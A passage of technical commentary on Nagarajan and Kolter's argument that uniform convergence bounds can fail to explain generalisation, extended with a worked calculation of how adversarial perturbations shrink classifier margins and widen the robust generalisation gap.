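The argument has several gaps, and Nagarajan and Kolter point out most of them. It concerns two-sided bounds, which fail here in the harmless direction, where the error on a sample is far above the true risk. A purely one-sided bound could be small here, but they think existing techniques are hard to make one-sided, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds also fail in their examples. The result does not cover training with an explicit penalty on the weights. Setting the noise weights to 0 gives a classifier with a small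 bound, but this does not explain why the original classifier generalises. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest algorithmic stability as an alternative, but the known stability bounds for adversarial training contain an attack term that does not shrink with more data.

Their example has no adversary. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, adds one. The weight vector has a length of about $6\sqrt n$, so an attack of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ lowers every margin by about $6\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $D$ equal to 100 million, an attack of length 0.005 lowers the margins by 3. New examples still have a margin of about 1, so the classifier is right on almost all of them, and uniform convergence fails as before. An attack of length 0.01 lowers the margins by 6. Training examples still have a margin of about 30, but the margin on new examples falls to about $-2$. The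 worst-case training risk is then 0 and the per-example worst-case risk is close to 1, so the robust generalisation gap is almost as large as the vacuous bound allows. A classifier that ignores the noise would withstand any attack shorter than 0.02.
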